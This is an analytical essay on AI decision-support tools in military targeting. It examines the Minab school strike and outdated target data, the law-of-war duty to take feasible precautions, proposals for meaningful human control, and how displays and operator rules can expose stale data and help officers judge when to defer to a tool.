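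Even a much shorter check might have worked here, since two minutes may be enough to find a school in a business directory. If Maven saved ten planners four hours each, those 40 hours would allow 1,200 two-minute checks, more than one for every target. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder. He also described targeting as a dying career field and said he could barely find people for it as early as 2017.

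More time alone wouldn't have saved the school, though. The wrong database entry had survived several reviews over the years, under no pressure from Maven or a war. Reviewers who consult only the database will repeat its errors however long they take. This is the best point in the software's defence, and it means we can't conclude from Minab that a slower process would have been safe.

Making target lists faster turns more old errors into strikes, just as the Air Force's tools produced more invalid options by producing more options. If 1% of a database's entries are out of date in a way that matters, a list of 100 targets will include one of them on average, and a list of 1,000 will include ten. Checks on the larger list must catch nine of those ten to keep wrong strikes at one.

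Nobody can work out the real error rate for 28 February from public information. One known error in more than 1,000 targets would mean an accuracy of 99.9% only if all the other strikes hit what planners thought they were hitting. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, UN investigators also examined a strike that day in Lamerd that killed 22 people, and found reasonable grounds to regard both strikes as war crimes. To estimate the error rate, someone would have to take a random sample of the day's targets, including those that caused no outcry, and compare each database entry with what was actually there.

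## What does the law of war require before acting on an uncertain recommendation?

The law of war allows a commander to act on uncertain information, but only after making every check feasible in the circumstances. It sets no minimum accuracy for software and no minimum time for review. The main text is the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty with more than 170 parties.

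### Verification and doubt

Article 57 of the Protocol requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout an operation. Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective, and must call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, stresses that last phrase because it requires attackers to assess what the object is now. A building isn't a lawful target just because it was a barracks ten years ago.

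Under Article 50 of the Protocol, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools.

The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to the Protocol. However, many of its rules also bind non-parties as customary law, which consists of practices that states follow because they consider them legally required. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, takes the view that the rules on attacking civilians and on precautions bind all three countries. Boothby is a retired air commodore who was deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services. The United States accepts the general rule on precautions as custom, according to Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*

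The presumption of civilian status has been more controversial. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* used to say that customary law included no such presumption. Since a 2023 revision, the manual has described a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

Unlike the threshold for acting, this presumption does not depend on how valuable the target might be. If only 28% of flagged vehicles are launchers, as in the earlier example, the threshold would allow an attack on one of them if destroying a launcher were worth more than about 2.6 times the harm of hitting a harmless vehicle. The law gives no percentage, but an attacker who knows that a vehicle is probably civilian can hardly claim a reasonable belief that it is military. The proportionality rule does weigh civilian harm against military advantage,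 but only for bystanders near a lawful target.

### What a commander should have known

Lawyers judge an attack on the information available when the commander decided, not on what came out later. Just Security describes the duty to attack only military objectives as independent of what the attacker believed, so a strike on a school is on its face a violation. But the United States considers the duty met if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was a military objective. A sincere but careless belief doesn't make the strike lawful, though it may reduce the blame.

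The word "available" is difficult to interpret. If it covers only what is in the target file, a staff can protect itself by not looking further. Boothby rejects this reading because attackers are responsible for obtaining as much relevant information as possible beforehand. Kumar reports that Australia, France, the Netherlands and Côte d'Ivoire interpret the rules as requiring accurate intelligence about protected sites and civilians' daily routines before an attack. The US manual, by contrast, says only that people using force must act in good faith on the information available to them at the time. It adds that mistakes and accidents are not by themselves violations of the duty to take precautions.

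An officer therefore can't rely on a decision support system's recommendation merely because it was the only information on the screen. The International Committee of the Red Cross's report *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* says that relying solely on one system's output is unlikely to satisfy the obligation to assess information from all available sources. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) argues that commanders must also verify the system's reliability, not only the target. An officer can't do this check during an attack, so in practice the duty would fall on whoever tests and approves the software.

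### What "feasible" means when time is short

The Protocol doesn't define "feasible". When Britain ratified the Protocol, it interpreted the word as "practicable or practically possible" given all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Those circumstances include the time available.

Suppose a drone operator sees a vehicle raising what looks like a missile, and a well-tested program gives a 90% chance that the vehicle is a launcher. The vehicle may fire within a minute. Checking its position against the no-strike list and looking for people nearby are both feasible because they take seconds. Another drone would take ten minutes to arrive, so sending one is not feasible. The commander may lawfully attack on a reasonable belief that the vehicle is a launcher, and an honest mistake would not in itself be a violation.

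Some checks are impossible in that minute only because nobody prepared for them. The crew of the Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado lacked the data links to see the wider airspace, but the commanders who deployed the battery had much longer than a minute to consider this. According to a report on NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, cited by Völkerrechtsblog, commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence about potential targets. The duty also continues after launch. If the missile has a camera and an operator can still divert it, watching the picture is a feasible precaution.

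Planners who put a fixed building on a target list months before a war have time to compare old and new satellite images, search public records and ask when anyone last confirmed what the building was. Just Security accepts that feasibility depends on time and resources, but argues that target data must at least be reasonably current. Data that are years out of date, it argues, are hard to reconcile with the duty to do "everything feasible" when the site is fixed, the area is open to observation and unclassified images show that the site has changed.

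The disputed case lies between these two, when a check was possible but would have slowed an operation whose pace the commander had chosen. The argument for excusing the commander who skipped the check is that military considerations count towards feasibility, and speed can have military value. According to the Los Angeles Times, planners of the February attack on Iran wanted strikes that would paralyse its military before it could respond. Spreading those strikes over two weeks to allow more checking would have defeated their purpose.

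The argument against letting a commander's own timetable decide what is feasible is that anyone could then shrink the duty to verify by setting a faster one. The ICRC holds that militaries must preserve enough time for people to deliberate. Citing US Army guidance, it notes that slowing down, or "tactical patience", is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties.

Tempo should probably count as a reason to skip a check only to the extent that it brings a military advantage that would be lost by checking. A surprise attack may justify hitting many targets at once, but it doesn't justify failing to check them the month before. A daily quota of approved targets is an even weaker reason to skip checks.

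What the law requires also depends on whose conduct is in question. An analyst with twenty seconds per target may have done everything feasible in that role, but the officer who set the pace could have allowed more time, assigned more staff or shortened the target list. Kumar quotes commentators who argue that, for this reason, the obligation to obtain information can extend up the chain of command to the highest levels.

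### The legal arguments about Minab

Most of the legal analyses of the Minab school strike date from March and April 2026, when only preliminary findings had leaked. They largely agree that the United States violated the law of war if those findings are right, but disagree about whether anyone committed a crime.

Just Security identifies two separate violations. The missiles hit a civilian object, and officers had not taken reasonable measures to verify its status. It considers the failure systemic because a lawyer's review based on the old classification wouldn't have revealed the error. It also asks whether anyone reassessed the target between missiles. It describes three arriving in rapid succession, while later reports mention two. A photo caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* puts two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart. That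 might have been enough time to reassess the target, so the investigation needs to establish the interval.

Human Rights Watch reached a similar conclusion in *Iran*, a statement from March. Its Washington director, Sarah Yager, said the findings showed a violation that "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake", even if nobody meant to hit a school. Human Rights Watch also says militaries should never base targeting decisions solely on automated recommendations.

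Völkerrechtsblog cites the legal scholar Marko Milanovic's point that journalists identified the school from open sources, which suggests that the military could have done so too. But the journalists knew in hindsight which building to look at, while the planners had more than 1,000 targets. The number of targets would be a good defence if the planners had faced them all at short notice, but it is a weaker one for a war that followed what Boothby calls a protracted build-up, with "every incentive and opportunity" for care.

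Boothby also thinks that Iran, by placing a school so close to a military compound, clearly breached its own duty under Article 58 to protect civilians from the effects of attacks. Under Article 51 of the Protocol, however, one side's breach doesn't release the other from its duty to take precautions. The school's location also matters less if the missiles that hit it weren't aimed at the compound. UN investigators concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

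Whether the strike was a war crime depends on the state of mind of those responsible. Just Security considers a prosecution under the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's treaty, unlikely to succeed because the statute generally requires intent and knowledge. The United States also isn't a party to it. Kumar, of Human Rights Watch, argues that recklessness can be enough, citing a 2003 judgment in which the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated reckless attacks on civilians as wilful. She acknowledges that experts disagree and that the US military generally understands "wilful" as deliberate. More than 100 US-based international law experts took a position close to hers in a joint statement on 2 April.

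In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), researcher Marta Bo argues that a gross failure to verify can be evidence of recklessness or even intent. She finds the failure in the Minab strike so obvious that it would be hard to deny that the targeting staff either intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one. That seems too strong on the known facts. An officer who never questions a database entry may be negligent, but consciously accepting a risk requires some awareness of it. The analyst's 2019 note about changes to the site would matter much more if someone who approved the target had read it.

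UN investigators went further than most of the lawyers, concluding in September that the US failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". They found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. An attack with a precise missile can count as indiscriminate because the term includes attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

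Just Security suggests a more practical charge, dereliction of duty under US military law, which can rest on negligence. The charge applies only to uniformed personnel, so it couldn't be brought against a civilian official who ordered the pace of the campaign or a company that supplied the software.

The US government's public statements mostly concern intent. In March, Hegseth said that the United States had "attempted in every way possible to avoid civilian casualties" (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, 2026, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*). In June, President Trump said that nobody had attacked a girls' school on purpose (Hindustan Times, *US strike on Minab school, anti-govt protest crackdown*). The White House and the State Department dismissed the UN report by attacking the Human Rights Council, which had commissioned it. A denial of intent is relevant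 to a war crime accusation, but it doesn't answer the charge that officers failed to make a feasible check. Hegseth did claim that they took every precaution, but he didn't say what anyone did to verify this building.

Bo says that targeting platforms of this kind let planners choose their datasets and have functions that flag the age of the data. If so, failing to configure the platforms properly would itself violate the duty to take precautions. Such functions might explain why some Centcom staff expected Maven to warn about old data, though it isn't clear what Maven could flag before Palantir added new checks after the strike.

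### Rules written for weapons

The duties in Article 57 fall on people, so they apply whether a recommendation comes from a program, a spreadsheet or a colleague. More detailed rules on military AI mostly concern weapons. The 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

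The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. These weapons can include functions that identify potential targets and point them out to the operator, so the directive may well cover a recommendation feature built into an air-defence battery. It doesn't clearly cover separate software that drafts a list of buildings for a headquarters, even if aircraft bomb those buildings the next morning. The UN talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons leave a similar gap. Their 2025 draft described such weapons as systems that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention.

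Article 36 of the Protocol also requires states to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Völkerrechtsblog notes a debate about whether decision support systems count as means or methods. If they don't, a state could field one without the legal review required for a new missile.

The proposals in the US Congress that followed Minab are partly about disclosure. The Straits Times reported in October 2026 that the Senate's draft defence bill, like the House's, would seek to force the release of the Minab report, and that the Senate's draft also covered other investigations of civilian harm. Those provisions could reveal how officers verified their targets, but they wouldn't set a standard for verification.

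### Human control over advice

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) proposes closing the gap by extending "meaningful human control", a requirement from the debate on autonomous weapons, to systems that only advise. Under this requirement, a person must have enough information, time and authority to make a real decision about the use of force.

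They mainly argue that a human who approves every attack may still be unable to stop a bad one. They distinguish inherent shortages of time from induced ones. Nuclear early warning is inherently short of time, because a missile usually arrives less than 30 minutes after launch. AI that detects launches faster may not give leaders the extra time some planners hope for. A false alarm could start a nuclear war, so somebody has to verify the detection, and this may take longer than the time the AI saved.

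The example given of an induced shortage is Gaza, where Israeli officers reportedly felt pressure to keep up with the machine's output. One source said superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. An officer who overrides the system also risks personal blame if he is wrong, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the AI.

Amoroso and colleagues conclude that this practice, if the reports are accurate, violated the duty to take precautions. They also argue that an army that knows that about 10% of its system's identifications are wrong accepts that it is virtually certain to attack unlawful targets, which they consider a breach of distinction and proportionality. The first argument is stronger. No army identifies targets perfectly by any method, and with 37,000 identifications, even a 1% error rate would make some wrong attacks practically certain. An army is at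 fault for its error rate when it chose not to make a feasible check that would have lowered it.

Under their proposal, a decision-maker must be in a position to do four things:

- assess whether the system's account of the facts is true
- form a considered judgement about its recommendation
- evaluate the likely effects of acting on it
- filter its information and advice

To make this possible, they recommend interfaces that slow down high-stakes decisions, clear responsibility at each stage, and training that teaches scepticism about the system as well as how to operate it. They would prefer a treaty but accept that one is unlikely soon, so they suggest putting the requirements into national doctrine and military manuals first.

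Advisory systems leave the decision to a human, but Amoroso and colleagues argue that time pressure, too much information and incentives from above often leave that person unable to verify a recommendation or disagree with it. The evidence on automation bias gives this argument some support, though most of it doesn't come from studies of serving officers.

A slower interface helps only when the time pressure is artificial. A ship's crew with seconds to fire an interceptor can't slow down, and could lose the ship if required to make a considered judgement first. In such cases, control has to come earlier, from the people who decide when to switch the system on and what it may treat as a threat.

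People are also imperfect safeguards, as the face-matching experiment showed, so a rule that guarantees time for review may not improve the decision.

Finally, the proposal may add little to existing law. Amoroso and colleagues themselves think existing law already implies meaningful control over advisory systems. But neither the "everything feasible" standard nor their four conditions specify how many targets one officer may review in an hour or how old a photograph may be, so a military manual that adopted the conditions would still have to set those limits.

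## How should a system present a quick option, and how should an operator weigh it?

An officer can judge a quick option faster if it comes with the facts that might count against it. For the twelve diverted fighters, a program could show something like this beside the plan:

| Line on the screen | Example |
|---|---|
| Plan | Seven aircraft to field 2, five to field 4 |
| Decide within | 10 minutes |
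| Oldest fact that matters | Field 4's runway, last photographed 50 minutes ago |
| Checked | Fuel, runway length, parking, known air defences |
| Not checked | Fuel trucks, damage since the photograph |
| What would change the plan | Field 4 closed: send its five aircraft to field 5 |
| Record | 34 of 40 similar plans worked in exercises |

CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025) advises commanders to ask similar questions before they adopt a system, such as how its developers collect the data and how often they update it. The officer needs the answers for this particular plan, because a database that is mostly current can still be wrong about one runway.

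### Age, source and record

The screen should show the age of the oldest fact a plan depends on, because an average can hide how old that fact is. If a plan depends on 40 facts, 39 from today and one from seven years ago, their average age is about two months, which sounds tolerable.

Operators also have to weigh the age of a record against how fast the thing it describes changes. If a launcher moves every half hour on average, at random times, a sighting from fifteen minutes ago has a 61% chance of still being right. If 5% of military buildings pass into civilian use each year, a building correctly recorded as military seven years ago has a 70% chance of still being military. The launcher sighting is therefore less reliable, but a screen that flags everything older than a day would flag only the building.

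A source label should identify the person or system that first made a claim. During the 2026 war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The Moderate Voice's *A False AI Report Nearly Started a War With China*, which summarises CNN's reporting, explains that an analyst had used a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship's manifest, and the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely and discovered the mistake. The claim looked like any other finding in the standard format. A label such as "chatbot's reading of the manifest, not confirmed" would have given every reader a reason to check the manifest.

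The system should list what it hasn't checked, because people tend to assume that anything it doesn't flag is fine, as some of Centcom's staff reportedly did with Maven. The list can't include everything, so it should start with whatever has ruined similar plans before.

The program can check which airfields affect the plan by rerunning the search with one airfield removed at a time. If the plan stays the same without field 3, nobody needs to spend a minute calling field 3.

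The record should give counts as well as a percentage, and it should come from cases like the present one. A tool might have produced 582 adequate plans out of 600 overall, but only five out of eight in dust storms. An officer in a dust storm needs both figures, because the 97% overall rate comes mostly from other weather, and five out of eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 24% to 91%. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* says that the reliability of frontier models varies enormously by task, and that if nobody has mapped how a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and then bypass it.

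### When to return no recommendation

Sometimes a program should abstain, returning "not enough information" instead of an option. If a program is right in 80 cases out of 100, and a mistake does five times as much harm as a right answer does good, acting on every answer has a net value of $80 - 20 \times 5 = -20$. Suppose the program withholds the 30 answers with the lowest confidence scores. If those include 18 of its 20 mistakes, officers act on 68 right answers and two wrong ones, for a net value of 58. But if the scores are unrelated to accuracy, withholding 30 answers removes only six mistakes on average, and the net value is still −14.

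Language models may often answer when they should abstain. War on the Rocks cites HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which models invented answers about things that don't exist up to 94% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a staff can also use ordinary code, rather than the model, to block strike recommendations for any building that nobody has confirmed as military within the past year.

When a program abstains, it should show the reason, because the remedy depends on it. If no plan has met the aspiration level yet, the staff can keep computing or lower the level. If nobody has seen field 4 since the attack, someone should call the field. When doing nothing would be disastrous, as for a ship under missile attack, the program should show its best guess and the probability instead of abstaining.

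### A few options, and when to replace them

Two tools in the Air Force's second DASH trial produced about 300 solutions per problem. Three would usually be more useful, as long as they don't all fail for the same reason. If each plan has an 80% chance of working and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of the three works is 99%. If all three depend on the same airfield and nothing else can go wrong, the chance is still 80%. To get plans that differ, the program can find one that meets the requirements, forbid the airfield it depends on most, and search again. The published DASH results don't compare short lists with long ones, so the argument for short lists rests on this arithmetic and on how little officers can read in a few minutes.

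An anytime algorithm can keep improving its plan while the officer reads. But if the screen changes after every small gain, he may never finish checking a plan. The program should keep the displayed plan fixed until it finds one that is better by enough to justify restarting the check. But if a new report makes the displayed plan unworkable, the program should interrupt him at once and mark the line that changed.

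### What experiments with displays found

Some evidence from aviation suggests that live updates on a system's confidence help. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a program that helps pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator. Half knew only the program's overall reliability, while the other half saw continually updated information about its confidence. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the program's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. This last result is especially relevant to satisficing, because an operator who accepts the first adequate option needs to notice if it stops working.

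Users may stop noticing a warning that is always on the screen. In 2020, Okamura and Yamada tested cues that appear only when a user clearly trusts a system too much or too little. According to slides from NDIA, an American defence industry association, any kind of cue improved the calibration of users' trust compared with no cue. A planning program could show such a cue when an officer has approved twenty plans in a row, spending ten seconds on each.

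*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested whether people catch more errors if the system makes them think before they see its advice. In an online experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and picked a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait thirty seconds, or click a button to see the advice. The table gives the share who picked the right ingredient. The last row is estimated from the other two.

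| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

Out of every 100 questions, thinking first led to about five more correct answers when the AI was wrong and about four fewer when it was right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Thinking first would be a bad choice on the ship, but it would still be a very good one for an officer if following a wrong recommendation kills people and rejecting a right one wastes a minute.

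One version of the immediate display also showed the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain, and people did no better with it than with the explanation alone. This seems to conflict with the pilots' results, but the pilots were professionals who could see whether the ice was clearing, while the online participants got a single number about a picture of a meal. An intelligence officer reading a confidence score for a building is probably more like the online participants, since he may not find out for days whether it was right.

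The same experiment shows that trust is a poor measure of how good a display is. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and liked least. An army that chooses a display by asking officers which they prefer could therefore end up with the one that helps them catch the fewest errors.

In the pilot study reported in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) asked 263 civilians with no medical training to choose which casualties to treat, then to rate a simulated decision-maker that had faced similar cases. The odds that participants trusted it were 1.87 times as high when it had made the same choice as they had. They trusted it somewhat less when it gave no explanation, but that difference could be chance ($p = 0.10$). Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations help most when the user already agrees,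 but their regression doesn't support this. The relevant estimates are far from significant and, if anything, point the other way. The study measured only trust and didn't score any choice as correct, so it can't show whether the extra trust was deserved. Agreement is a weak reason to trust a tool, since one that makes the same mistakes as the officer will agree with him even when he is wrong.

### Five questions for the operator

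An officer who has a quick option in front of him can ask:

1. Is the deadline real? What will have changed on the ground in two minutes, ten minutes or a day?
2. What would a wrong action cost, compared with the gain from a right one and the harm from doing nothing?
3. How likely must the option be to be adequate? The costs set the threshold for acting, and he should compare it with the tool's record in similar cases, adjusted for the age of the data.
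4. Which single check would most change the decision, and is there time for it?
5. Is there a first step he can take back, and what will he do if the option fails?

A check is worth roughly the chance that it changes the decision, multiplied by what the change would save, minus the harm caused by the delay. If no possible result would change the decision, the check is worth nothing.

After acting, the operator should look for signs that the option is failing and be ready to revise it, as the pilots with the updated display did. The time needed to answer the five questions varies widely between situations, as the following four cases show.

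The deadline for rerouting the fighters is real because their fuel is limited. Doing nothing loses aircraft, so the officer needs the best plan available, even if he is far from certain of it. The most useful check is a call to field 4. If there is a 15% chance that a missile has hit its runway, and the five aircraft would have nowhere else to go, the call saves 0.75 aircraft on average. Asking for a better weather forecast that has a 2% chance of saving two aircraft saves only 0.04 on average.

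He doesn't have to wait for a reply from field 4. Suppose it is 20 minutes away and field 5 is another eight minutes beyond it. The aircraft have 30 minutes of fuel before they start using their reserve, so they can set off now and still divert to field 5 if field 4 is cratered. If field 4 were 25 minutes away, the same diversion would use three minutes of their ten-minute reserve. A satisficing program could add the requirement that every aircraft be able to reach a second field.

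A crew defending its ship has only seconds, so it must work out beforehand how bad each possible mistake would be. In the earlier example, it needed to be 48% sure that the object was a missile and not an airliner. The best check is the one that distinguishes the two fastest, such as whether the object is climbing or descending. The screen should show the trend in altitude, because a single reading can't show which way the object is moving.

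The crew can turn the ship, launch decoys and broadcast a warning straight away, because none of these harms an airliner. A fallback weapon also raises the threshold for firing the long-range interceptor. Suppose a close-in gun stops half of all missiles and fires only at objects diving towards the ship, which an airliner wouldn't do. Holding back the interceptor is then less dangerous, so the crew should be about 65% sure before firing it, instead of 48%.

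**Striking a moving launcher.** Suppose the launcher may soon drive away but isn't about to fire. As in the earlier drone example, the recommendation has an 80% chance of being right, the harm from a mistake is five times the gain from being right, and the opportunity shrinks by about 5% a minute. A missile takes six minutes to arrive. A drone can check the vehicle in five minutes, and its check has a 90% chance of being correct.

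| What the officer does | Value |
|---|---|
| Launches without checking | −0.41 |
| Checks, then launches | 0.32 |
| Launches, checks during the flight and diverts if the drone doesn't confirm | 0.43 |

The last choice works because the officer can still divert the missile after launching it. But if an enemy jams the link and the missile continues to the vehicle, this becomes the worst choice instead of the best. The missile should therefore divert to empty ground unless it receives a confirmation. An officer may also be reluctant to waste a missile that is already in the air, so he should decide before launch what he needs to see to confirm the strike. This calculation doesn't replace the legal duty to make every feasible check before launching.

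**Striking a building on an old list.** There is usually no real deadline in this case. Planning a day's air strikes takes 72 hours under the US military's standard process, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, so a two-minute search of public listings can't plausibly delay anything. If the building's record is seven years old and had an 80% chance of being right when it was new, the chance that the building is still military is about 56%. If wrongly striking is five times as bad as wrongly holding off, the officer needs to be at least 83% sure. The program should return "not enough information", and the officer should give the aircraft another target until somebody confirms this one. The building comes off the list if the new evidence shows it is a school, and if it turns out to be a headquarters, the delay has done very little harm.

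The case of the Chinese ship was more like that of the building than that of the launcher. Unless the ship was about to reach a port, US forces could have followed it while someone reread the intelligence on its cargo.

### When to defer to the tool

This checking helps only if the officer improves on the system's recommendations. Participants in *To Trust or to Think* scored 56–57% with the AI's help but would have scored 75% by accepting all its advice. Hua and colleagues' participants also overruled too many correct verdicts. Wood and colleagues cite Fritz (2024), who argues that people should defer to decision support systems under certain conditions.

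Suppose a tool correctly judges whether a vehicle is a launcher 90% of the time, and an officer does so 70% of the time. Before either makes a judgment, the vehicle is equally likely to be a launcher or not, and their errors are independent. The tool is right and the officer wrong in $0.9 \times 0.3 = 27\%$ of all cases, and the reverse is true in $0.1 \times 0.7 = 7\%$. The tool is therefore right in 79% of their disagreements, so the officer shouldn't overrule it on a hunch.

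But an officer who believes the tool shouldn't always act on it. If the tool identifies a launcher and he disagrees, the probability that it is right is 79%. That is below the 83% he needs when the harm from a mistake is five times the gain from being right. If he agrees, the probability rises to 95%. Unless the stakes are low, his disagreement is therefore a good reason to hold fire or look again, even though he is probably wrong.

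Outside evidence changes the result much more than a hunch does. If the officer has a report from a source that is right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent of the tool's, the report is right in 68% of the cases where the two disagree. Deferring to the tool makes sense only if its record comes from similar cases and the officer knows nothing relevant that the tool lacks.

The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion article, bases its case for deferring to machines on speed rather than accuracy. If an enemy lets machines act without waiting for people, human review can be a handicap as well as a safeguard. The article starts with cyber defence, citing an industry tracker showing that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first known exploitation fell below a year around 2021 and below a day in 2026. Cyber defence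 is a good candidate for deference because a defender can often undo a mistake, for example by reconnecting a computer that the program cut off. The article acknowledges that lethal decisions are harder, and it still favours having a person decide in most defence work.

Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (The Defence Horizon Journal), would allow less deference. He recommends rules requiring human verification of lethal actions, especially those likely to kill civilians. CSET would match the speed and number of decisions to the risk. Its example is the US Navy's Close-in Weapons System, a ship's last-ditch gun that can fire autonomously. The Navy switches on that setting only under strict conditions and by a well-known protocol.

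CSET's approach suits the ship better. Requiring a sailor to verify each target for the gun would add delay and probably little judgement, but an officer can usefully verify that no airliners are nearby before switching the gun on. Both approaches call for a person to check the building on the old list.

### Rules to set before the fight

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons leaves out decision support systems, so a headquarters may have to write its own rules for quick options. It could allow them freely where officers can reverse a mistake, such as when moving a surveillance drone. Where inaction would be disastrous, it could allow them under preset conditions. For any strike on a fixed target, it could require outside evidence. CSET adds that commanders should be able to withdraw a system as conditions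 change, and should not give one designed for specialists to people who can't spot its errors. For example, a senior commander may not notice omissions in a language model's summary that a trained intelligence officer, who knows the reports better, might catch.

The rules also need to specify who may override a recommendation. For planned strikes, anyone who reviews a target should be able to stop the strike without permission, because a pause does little harm. On the ship, only one named officer should have that power, because giving it to everyone could be fatal. Only someone who doesn't have to meet a target quota should be able to lower the aspiration level. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, shares the concern that fear of blame pushes commanders towards the machine's answer. One remedy is to ask officers for a short reason when they accept a high-stakes recommendation,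 not only when they reject one, so that agreeing is no longer the easier way to avoid blame.

CSET also recommends formal qualifications for operators, frequent certification of units, an AI safety officer in each unit, and a central store of incident reports. Mackiewicz wants independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure, and after-action reports on the AI's successful choices as well as its failed ones. Those reports matter for the display, because a headquarters that records only failures can't calculate that 34 of 40 similar plans succeeded. When the vendor replaces the model, the headquarters also has to restart the count, or at least test a sample of old cases.

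Staffs need to stay able to plan without the tool so that they can judge its plans and take over when it fails. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) argues that commanders develop intuition through practice and that working with AI can erode it. It also warns of "algorithmic monoculture", in which people who rely on the same models come to think alike and so are less likely to notice what the models miss. The argument is theoretical, but it fits Reichenbach and colleagues' finding that people were at greater risk of doing badly when an aid disappeared. *What Fast Decisions Depend On* (Wolfberg, 2026) also attributes good decisions under pressure to prior practice and rehearsal.

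Smaller staffs make the problem worse. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that one US Army corps used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. If the software fails during a war, those 20 can't do the work of 2,000, however well they have practised. The headquarters would need a shorter target list and a rule for choosing which targets to drop.

A staff can keep in practice by writing one plan in ten by hand before it sees the tool's version. If it produces 60 plans a week and each handmade plan takes 19 minutes, as in the Air Force's third trial, this takes just under two hours a week. An officer from another team can then grade both versions without knowing which is which. After a few months, the staff would know how its plans compare with the tool's on its own work, and so when it ought to defer to the tool.
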